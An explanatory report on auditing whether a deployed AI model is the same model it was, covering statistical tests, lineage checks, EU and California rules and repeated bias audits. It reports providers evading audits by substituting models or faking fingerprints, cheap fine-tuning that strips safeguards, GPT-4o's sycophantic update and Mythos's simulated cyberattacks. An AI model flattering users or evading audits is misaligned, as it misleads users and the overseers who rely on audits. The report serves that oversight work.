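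Under the same broad null hypothesis, the MMD and rank-based tests detected none of the 10% substitutions tried with short answers. The developers of the new method ran this comparison, which covers only two claimed models, and they had to adapt both older tests. But the older tests lose power once their thresholds have to allow for every legitimate setting. An audit by the new method costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on one chip, though like the rank-based test it needs the weights. The simulated providers substituted answers at random, whereas a real provider could check each substituted answer and withhold the most unusual ones.

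### Token probabilities and fingerprints

An auditor who can see log probabilities can detect changes much more cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token of output and compare the average log probabilities with earlier ones. Their method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the first token of the answer, without its log probabilities. Both methods can monitor a closed model because they compare the service with its own past behaviour.

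A check sensitive enough to detect one step of fine-tuning can alert the auditor that the model has changed, but one step will rarely change a refusal rate enough to matter. The auditor still has to repeat the original test to find out whether the finding holds.

If the provider also shares the random seed it used to choose words, an auditor with the weights can check a particular answer. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this with the MMD and rank-based tests, which can only show that a set of answers fits the reference distribution.

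Other methods look for a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern of answers that distinguishes one model from others. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and compares a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official API, so it doesn't need the weights. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With only 16 comparisons, however, a test with a false-alarm rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

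*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) asks models to generate random output. It starts with a small pilot to estimate how many requests the audit will need, then estimates what fraction of the traffic goes to another model. Fingerprints work best when providers aren't trying to imitate them. *API-TAIL* cites research showing that a provider can fake them.

### Whether a quantized copy is the same model

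Quantization saves the provider money and usually has little effect on average scores, so auditors will often encounter it. Whether a quantized copy should count as the tested model depends on how much difference the test allows. Gao and colleagues accepted only full-precision and 16-bit weights, so an 8-bit copy counted as different. *API-TAIL* includes 8-bit and 4-bit weights among its legitimate configurations, so a quantized copy normally passes. One Gemma endpoint with 4-bit weights failed less than 1% of audits with short answers and 13.5% of those with long ones. Neither standard is wrong, but an auditor who reports that a service "passed" should also report what the test allowed.

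A model's average score can barely move even when many of its individual answers change. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Storing Qwen2.5-7B's weights in 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions but raised its accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, because 96 decisions became right and 94 became wrong. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B changed 37.6% of its decisions. Changes in both directions are also common elsewhere. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that wrong answers were at least twice as likely to change as right ones, but there are usually fewer wrong answers, so the gains and losses can nearly cancel out.

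*The Vulnerability Window* explains these changes with a simple model. Let m be the margin by which the original model prefers one answer, and suppose quantization adds random noise with standard deviation σ. The decision changes if the noise outweighs the margin, which happens with probability

P(flip | m) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 31% for a margin of half a standard deviation, 2.3% for two and 0.1% for three. The formula tends to predict too many flips, but it is right about where they occur. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the changed decisions had margins below two standard deviations.

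*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found the same pattern in two other models. For one of them, the original was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of the questions, but these accounted for 86% of the changed answers under one 4-bit format and 98% under one 8-bit format. The 4-bit version also gave a different answer to 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident.

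A model's internal scores can also shift without changing its answer. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) quantized a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. Only 265 of 9,000 answers changed, but the scores behind the answers shifted, more in the 4-bit version than in the 8-bit version. An auditor who only counts changed answers will miss these shifts, which could make the model more likely to change its answer after a later update.

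When Tarn's owner quantized the checkpoint, refusals fell from 980 to 976 out of 1,000. The new version might have complied with 10 requests that the old one refused, and refused 6 that the old one answered. With those 16 changed decisions, it would pass a test that allows the refusal rate to change by one percentage point, but fail one that allows at most 1% of individual decisions to change. The first test is enough to support the finding that Tarn refuses 98% of these requests. If the auditor had reported that Tarn refuses every request in a particular dangerous category, even one of the 10 could make the finding false. The choice of prompts also matters, because decisions on borderline requests are the most likely to change.

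### Tests of lineage for open weights

If a published model fails an equality test, an auditor may still want to know whether it descends from the tested model. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models to carry out harmful tasks or disable safeguards. The publisher of such a model may not disclose its parent.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses weights to test whether two models are related by descent. Networks that start from different random weights end up with their hidden units in unrelated orders, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps the units in the same order. An auditor can therefore measure how similar two checkpoints are, then repeatedly shuffle one network's hidden units and measure again. If the original order gives a higher similarity than any of 999 shuffled versions, the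 p-value is 0.001, which is strong evidence that the models are related.

Someone who wanted to hide the relationship could shuffle the units after fine-tuning without changing the model's behaviour. The paper includes a version of the test that first matches corresponding units in the two models. This version can still work after shuffling, several other disguises and some changes to the architecture.

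*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a score that also uses only the weights. In experiments with GPT-2 and smaller networks, every descendant scored higher than every unrelated model, even after fine-tuning, merging, quantization or pruning (removing some weights). Disguises that preserved the model's function did not change its score. The score also correctly classified ten public LLaMA-2 checkpoints, three of which were related to the original. These are small samples, mostly of old models, and the method works only if the two checkpoints have compatible structures.

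The score treats distilled models as unrelated to their teacher because they do not inherit its weights, so it could miss a model that had learned the teacher's unwanted behaviour. Most lineage scores also give the same result in whichever order the two checkpoints are compared, so they cannot show which is the parent. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses this by comparing both with a third checkpoint from the same family.

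Without the weights, an auditor has to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was derived from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) checks whether two models' outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. In tests on over 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the method reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real relationships. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the method would work for current leading systems.

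Models can also give similar answers because they learned from the same data, even if they share no weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) concludes that outputs can help identify a model's likely relatives but cannot reliably establish its exact descent. Knowing the likely relatives may be enough for an auditor who has learned of a flaw in a widely used model and needs to decide which other models to check first.

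## When rules count a changed model as a new one

An equality test can show that a service has changed since its audit. Laws and company policies determine whether the change creates a new model, which someone must then assess, and they set different standards for what counts as the same model.

Suppose Tarn's owner releases an update. The owner has trained the checkpoint further, using 0.01% of the original training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training took), and added a tool that lets Tarn click and type in a web browser on its own. Tarn then refuses 979 of the auditor's 1,000 requests, down from 980. Another company sells hospitals software that runs on Tarn and sorts emergency patients by priority. After the update, this software puts 52% of patients over 75 in the high-priority group, up from 40%. The update creates a new system under some rules but leaves Tarn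 the same model under others.

### Models and systems in European law

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems. A company that offers a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the company must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

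The duties for a system depend mainly on its use. A system is "high-risk" if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. It is also normally high-risk if its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including recruitment and education. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including those on data, human oversight and accuracy.

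Tarn's owner provides both a model and a system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a company that puts its own model into its own system has both sets of duties. The triage company provides a high-risk system but not a model, because it builds on someone else's.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose and from 2 August 2028 to those under product-safety law. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A provider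 could therefore postpone its duties by launching early and avoiding significant design changes.

### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, after release, that the provider had "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the law treats the changed system as a new one, which needs a new conformity assessment. If a third party made the change, that party becomes the provider. The concept comes from product law, and EU guidance on that law allows providers to reuse tests of anything the change did not affect.

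This standard is based on a system's function and purpose. It also matters whether the provider planned the change, but the number of changed weights does not matter in itself. If two providers make the same update and only one assessed it in advance, only the provider that didn't assess it has a new system. Similarly, under the Act, a system that keeps learning in use does not become a new one as long as the changes stay within limits that the provider assessed at the start.

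Schnurr works through the case of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its staff start using the system to judge existing employees for promotion, feed it performance reviews and attendance records, and add a feature that analyses video recordings. If the first assessment did not cover these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. He finds smaller changes harder to classify:

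- The retailer uses the system for all its advertised jobs.
- It retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift performance between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly affects accuracy.

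Changing the settings leaves the code and training data untouched, but different people may get interviews. Whether a change requires a new assessment depends partly on how broadly the provider wrote the first one, since a broad assessment allows more changes. Schnurr calls this breadth a strategic choice because it determines who has to pay for re-assessment later. Similarly, a provider under function+ can choose a profile that suits it.

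The definition also works poorly when several systems feed into one another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score the risk of surgery and another to warn staff when a patient gets worse afterwards. The warning system sets its alarm threshold from the risk score. The scoring system's provider retrains it under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update is unlikely to be a substantial modification, but the warning system now receives scores unlike those in its validation tests and may miss patients it used to flag, even though nobody has changed it. An auditor who found the warning system's files unchanged would still have to check its inputs.

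A general-purpose assistant has usually had no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. Under a separate rule in the Act, a company that makes such a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it makes no technical changes. The rule clearly covers a company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on an assistant like Tarn. It is less clear whether it covers a company whose staff rank applicants themselves but ask the assistant to summarise the CVs. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. His publisher, the think tank CERRE, acknowledges support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how the rule is interpreted.

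Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. The EU's AI Office was still preparing them in June 2026, according to Schnurr. The Legal 500 reported that, as of 20 November 2026, the Commission had also not adopted its final guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Schnurr recommends lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, covering the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the arrangements for human oversight. He points to draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which defines substantial modification similarly. Under that guidance, a software update is substantial if it brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate.

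### The lifecycle of a general-purpose model

The European Commission identifies general-purpose models by lineage. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds the network's general abilities. Anything the provider later does to the model "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". The Commission chose this broad definition because providers repeatedly distil, quantize and merge models, which makes it hard to separate one model from the next.

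By this standard, Tarn is still the same model after the update, and it would be even if its owner trained it to refuse nothing. Because a general-purpose model remains the same model, its owner's existing duties continue. The owner must keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, assess that risk throughout the lifecycle. A high-risk system, by contrast, needs a fresh assessment when it is found to be new.

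Merged models are hard to classify under this definition. If Tarn's owner averaged its checkpoint with one from a separate pre-training run, the merged model would have two parents, and the guidelines' passage on lifecycles does not specify which parent's lifecycle it would continue.

### The one-third threshold

A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. That company takes on a provider's duties for the modified model only if its changes cause "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the company used more than a third as much compute on its changes as the original training took. If the company cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not.

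Suppose Tarn took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and its owner licenses the weights to another company. The table compares Tarn with two smaller models.

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | Threshold if the modifier knows it | Threshold if it cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no systemic risk | 3 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Large model, systemic risk | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
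| Tarn, systemic risk | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

For Tarn, the fixed amount makes the threshold 30 times lower. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify Tarn would be the provider of the result only if it could not find out Tarn's training compute.

Small fine-tuning runs fall far below either threshold. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data, so if the network stays the same size, a third of the compute means about a third of the data. If Tarn's owner trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the licensee would have to train it on more than 10 trillion to become a provider. Fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would use 10 million tokens, a millionth of that amount.

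Modifications that use far less than a third of the original compute can transform a model's behaviour. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for less than 20 cents, after which it followed nearly any harmful instruction. Compute is therefore a poor measure of how much a modification changes refusals. A company could also use more than a third of the original compute to train a model on text much like its original training data and barely change its behaviour.

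The European Commission's documents differ on how strictly the threshold applies. Under the guidelines, the test is whether the change is significant, and compute is only an indicator. A regulator could therefore argue that ten examples were enough. But in its published answers to common questions, the Commission says that a modifier becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when it uses more than a third of the original compute. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

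The European Commission justifies the high threshold by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should take over the duties. Fine-tuning that uses little compute is easier to foresee, and the original provider can test for it before release. But such tests show only that someone could remove the safeguards. If the licensee then removes them, it has no duty as a model provider to assess its copy. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

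A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

The rule depends on who does the training, so identical files can have different legal status. If Tarn's owner trained it on another 12 trillion tokens, the result would count as the same model, but if the licensee did the same training and got the same file, the licensee would become the provider of a modified model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the owner's API, it may be unclear which of them modified the model. The Commission would decide case by case, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

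### Versions of one model in the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Its glossary states that "there may be many different versions of the same model", and these may differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share their weights but have different safeguards, fit this description.

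The meaning of "model" depends on the context. When a provider assesses systemic risk, the word covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions. Assessing only the public version would therefore be too narrow. When a provider compares two models, the word means a single version of each. The Code's safety chapter applies to models, not systems, but it requires providers to consider foreseeable surrounding software and computing resources.

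A provider that signs the Code of Practice gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to believe that a change has seriously undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include further training, "access to additional tools" and more computation when the model answers. A new tool can require an update even if the weights stay the same, and a better method of testing can require one even if the model doesn't change. If a deliberate change triggers an update, the provider must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change, though it can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

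One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as help with cyberattacks. Appendix 2 sets three conditions for the reference model:

- It was on the market before the publication of the Code's safety chapter in July 2025, or the provider has completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and reported to the AI Office.
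- The provider knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

- The provider does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant quick benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The provider may ignore small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
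- No known difference in architecture, capabilities, behaviour, tools or safeguards could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

This test of relative risk is asymmetric. A weaker model can count as similarly safe to, or safer than, a stronger one, but the reverse may not hold. The benchmark condition is functional and would be weak on its own, because networks with equal scores can behave very differently. The last condition adds structural evidence, though only about differences the provider knows of.

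The conditions also limit gradual drift. A version that skipped parts of the assessment does not appear to qualify as a reference for the next one, because the Code requires reference models to have had a full assessment, except for models from before July 2025. If each version could use the one before it as a reference, many negligible increases could add up to a large one. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment.

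### California's SB 53 and the developers' own triggers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

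Each large developer thus chooses its own standard of sameness, which meets Glukhov's demand that people declare the standard they use. A developer can choose a lenient standard, but the published explanation at least lets outsiders check whether the developer followed its own rule.

The leading developers had already adopted policies on when to retest a model. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force during 2025, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines training compute with improvements in training methods. It also required one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Both triggers concern how the developer produced the model, so they are closer to lineage than to function, although Anthropic used them to estimate gains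 in capability.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, relies more on function and the conditions of use. It covers new frontier models and smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers deployment changes that make an earlier report inapplicable, such as releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model or adding significant features. This could address the danger of cheap fine-tuning in advance, because OpenAI would have to consider it when first letting customers fine-tune the model.

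Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A version that became less safe without becoming more capable might not meet this condition.

Companies can rewrite these policies at any time, so an auditor who relies on one should record both the policy's version and the model's.

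### New device identifiers for medical software

EU law on medical devices requires each device to have an identifier, the UDI-DI, which hospitals and regulators use to look it up. The manufacturer of medical software needs a new one whenever a modification changes the software's original performance, its safety or intended use, or the interpretation of data. The law's examples of such modifications are new or modified algorithms, database structures, operating platforms, architecture and user interfaces. The test is functional even though these examples are mostly structural, because the modification has to change one of the listed properties.

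Minor revisions, such as bug fixes and security patches, need only a new production identifier, which distinguishes one release of the software from another. Important changes need a new device identifier (UDI-DI). Version numbers on Hugging Face mostly don't separate small changes from important ones. A new UDI-DI does not mean the software has passed a new assessment.

### Tarn's update under each rule

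The table shows what each rule implies for the update to Tarn, assuming that the European rules on high-risk systems already apply and that Tarn's owner has adopted the company policy in question.

| Rule | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of file hashes | Structure | Different checkpoint |
| Substantial modification | Function and purpose, relative to the provider's plans | Triage software: probably a new system, unless its provider had planned for the change. Tarn: not covered as a general assistant |
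| Commission guidelines, update by the owner | Lineage | Same model |
| Commission guidelines, same training by a licensee | Lineage, with compute as an indicator of change | Licensee probably not a provider, since 0.01% is far below a third |
| Code of Practice | Function, tools and safeguards | New version of the same model; a full assessment before release if the browser tool undermines the earlier case for safety |
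| SB 53 | The developer's own criteria | New report only if the owner's published criteria call the change substantial |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Compute and accumulated improvements | No new assessment, unless six months' worth of improvements have built up |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Function and conditions of use | New assessment if the browser tool makes the earlier report inapplicable |
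| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Function | New assessment if the browser tool counts as a meaningful new capability |
| Medical device identifier | Function and purpose | New UDI-DI for the triage software if the shift for older patients changes its performance |

Most of the disagreement comes from the browser tool and the triage results. Neither counts for much under a rule based only on the amount of training, because there was little extra training and the tool needed none. The rules on high-risk systems and medical devices focus on effects on patients, so they can require action even though Tarn's refusal rate is almost unchanged.

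None of these results determines whether an earlier audit finding still holds. The finding that Tarn refuses about 98% of the auditor's requests is still true after an update that may require a new risk assessment. If the owner had instead trained Tarn to refuse nothing, the finding would be false, although the Commission would still count Tarn as the same model.

The triage company's more immediate problem is that it may not know Tarn has changed. If its software calls Tarn by an alias, the new checkpoint could reach hospitals before anyone has compared the results for older patients. If Tarn's owner offers a dated name, the company could use that until it has run its own tests. The Legal 500 reports that the Digital Omnibus also requires written agreements with suppliers of AI models, tools and components for high-risk systems, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches.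 The triage company could use its agreement to require notice of every new checkpoint and enough time to test it before the old one is withdrawn.

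## What changes between checkpoints, and where a behaviour entered training

A company that has time to test a new checkpoint before the old one disappears still has to find out what changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how much one finding changed over 13 months while providers updated, redirected and retired the underlying models. The length of that period matters because New York City, for example, lets employers rely on one bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

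### One audit, repeated three times

The audited system screens startups for a venture capital fund. A language model reads a short pitch and a founder profile, then decides whether to invest and how much, in euros. Within each comparison, the pitch stays the same and only the founder's name, pronouns and university change. The names signal gender and one of six origins. Half the founders went to Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half to the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. In each run, a model judges 216 profiles 25 times each, for 5,400 calls. Facchini collected data on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18–19 October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total.

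The main finding is an "elite premium", the extra money that a model gives to founders from the three famous universities. Facchini claims only that the premium is large enough to track, not that it is unfair. The study reports it as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts.

A year later, only one of the four original models was still available in the same way.

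| Model audited in September 2025 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 (OpenAI) | Still available in September 2026; OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 |
| gemini-2.0-flash (Google) | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 |
| mistral-large-2411 (Mistral) | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Its host, Together AI, withdrew it from the access route that the audit used on 14 May 2026 |

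GPT-4.1's elite premium fell from d = 0.47 to 0.37, or from €16,950 to €12,966, although the model kept the same name, including its date. The prompt files from the two dates are identical byte for byte, so a change of wording cannot explain the fall.

Whether the fall is statistically clear depends on whether the auditor wants to generalise beyond the 36 founder names used in the calls. If every call counts as a separate observation, the p-value is 0.029 after correcting for tests of nine effects. But answers about the same name resemble one another, and a test of whether the result would hold for other names gives 0.084 before the correction and 0.585 after it. Testing all nine effects together gives better evidence of change (p = 0.005). The largest change was in the premium for French names over white American ones, which fell from 0.30 to zero. Five weeks later the elite premium was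 0.38, almost the same as in September 2026.

The 2025 responses contain no record of which model produced them, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The only evidence that they came from GPT-4.1 is the code that made the calls.

### The same bias in other sizes and forms

Facchini also compared each original model with its provider's newer one. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the language-learning pitch, across five providers, but its size varied.

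| Provider | Gap in the original | Gap in the successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 (d = 0.37) | €24,987 (d = 0.34) |
| Google | €32,141 (d = 0.42) | €21,051 (d = 0.41) |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 (d = 0.24) | €75,055 (d = 0.77) |
| Mistral | €24,084 (d = 0.23) | €19,691 (d = 0.51) |

The gap in euros and d can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's gap nearly doubled while d fell slightly, because the successor's amounts were more spread out. Mistral's gap shrank while d more than doubled, because the standard deviation dropped from €106,000 to €39,000. An auditor's report that "the bias grew" is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure.

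DeepSeek is the only provider whose change in the gap stays statistically clear after correction across all four pairs. Its bias also shifted from how much founders received towards whether they were funded at all. The original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the successor 33 points more often. Among funded founders, elite founders' lead in the amount received fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at funded founders would have concluded that more than two thirds of the bias had gone.

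Only the OpenAI pair ran on the same day. The other three pairs were measured a year apart, so their differences reflect both the change of model and anything else that changed in that year.

In the October round, six models judged the same founders with six different pitches, including a bookkeeping tool, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. The elite premium was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions were all from GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of the other five models, the largest premium was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest. GPT-4.1's premium changed only 1.3-fold in a year, so an auditor who switched pitches between two audits could easily mistake the effect of the pitch for a change in the model. However, the pitches ran in the same order for every model, so some of the variation between pitches could come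 from the time of the call.

### Evidence anchoring, and how far one task supports it

Facchini separates two ways a provider can make an audit result out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model behind a name but changes how it runs, for example its servers, safety filters or default settings. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed Fable 5 with a new safety filter and the same weights. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

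Facchini interprets the change in GPT-4.1 as version drift but cannot rule out that OpenAI silently swapped the model, because outputs alone do not distinguish the two. The 163 configuration codes that Ristea and Mavroudis recorded under this dated name are consistent with frequent server changes, but do not show that any of these changes affected the premium.

According to the theory of evidence anchoring, how long an audit result can serve as evidence depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on whether the organisation responsible for the system also controls changes to it. In Facchini's case, the property belongs to the class and the provider controls the changes. The theory then predicts that the bias will persist, but that the evidence about any one model will expire without the auditor being able to tell when. One remedy is to audit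 the class by testing several models and their successors. The alternative is to give the customer more control through stable versions, binding notice periods and a record in every response of which model produced it.

A review of 43 passages from providers' contracts and documentation supports the point about visibility. No contract guaranteed a stable model. Stated notice periods for generally available models ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice, although their policies stated six. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. One person classified the passages with help from a language model.

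There is strong evidence that the elite premium persists, but little evidence that other properties do. Facchini chose the elite premium because it was likely to be large and present in every model, which made persistence easier to find. The French-name premium in the same study disappeared within a year, at least for the names tested. The proposed explanation for a shared bias, that all the models learned from similar data, is plausible, but the study did not examine any training data.

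The prediction that evidence expires is easy to confirm by comparing a model with its successor. With thousands of calls per model, a test of nine effects will nearly always find some difference between two separately trained networks. Looking for changes in a model that kept its name is a more demanding test, and the only evidence of such a change over a year comes from GPT-4.1. That evidence is harder to interpret because Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same name and settings. One repeat per model is too few to tell whether Anthropic changed something or runs ordinarily vary that much. If they do, GPT-4.1's change is less remarkable.

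Facchini also formed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, and the study covers only one of the four ways to pair a class or single model with provider or customer control. The results are a good reason to date every fairness finding and repeat the test after a known change, but they do not show how long a finding holds. An audit of the class can establish that elite founders get more money, but a new test would still be needed to measure how much more the current model gives them.

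### GPT-4o: a change that the existing tests missed

In less than a week in April 2025, the name "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to three configurations. OpenAI finished rolling out new weights with the old system prompt on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the prompt to reduce the model's flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old weights, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was version drift. The new weights were product drift if a retrained checkpoint counts as a replacement, although the European Commission's lineage rule would treat it as the same model.

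OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update became sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

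Automated tests of the new checkpoint generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so comparing its scores with the old checkpoint's would have shown no reason to withhold the update. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

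### Mythos Preview: different scores from two checkpoints

Scores can also differ between checkpoints in a way that looks like a change in the model when chance would explain it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint AISI tested of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint with the same name finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. Anthropic also supplied this newer checkpoint to partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

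Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two checkpoints were equally good. There were nine successes in 20 attempts, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which nine attempts succeed. If the checkpoints are equally good, all of these ways are equally likely. There are 120 ways to choose three successes from the earlier checkpoint's ten attempts and 210 ways to choose six from the newer one's ten, so 120 × 210 = 25,200 ways produce the observed split. The table adds the more extreme splits.

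| Earlier checkpoint | Newer checkpoint | Number of ways |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 25,200 |
| 2 | 7 | 5,400 |
| 1 | 8 | 450 |
| 0 | 9 | 10 |

These add up to 31,060. The reverse splits, in which the earlier checkpoint does better, add the same number again, so the p-value is 62,120 / 167,960, or about 0.37. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons, so these counts are weak evidence that the checkpoints differ. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes in ten attempts to bring the p-value below 0.05. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need roughly 50 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

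The newer checkpoint is still probably better. It also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never did. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, this gap has a p-value of 0.21. But both results favour the newer checkpoint, and AISI reports stronger cyber results for it generally. Comparing the number of steps completed in each attempt would use more of the data than counting finished attacks.

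### Searching through saved checkpoints

A developer that has kept its checkpoints can find out when a behaviour appeared by running the same test on them. Suppose Tarn has started to flatter its users, and its owner has 64 checkpoints from across training. The first does not flatter but the last does, so the owner tests one in the middle. If it flatters, the change came earlier, otherwise later. Each test halves the range, so six are enough to narrow the start of the flattery to the gap between two neighbouring checkpoints.

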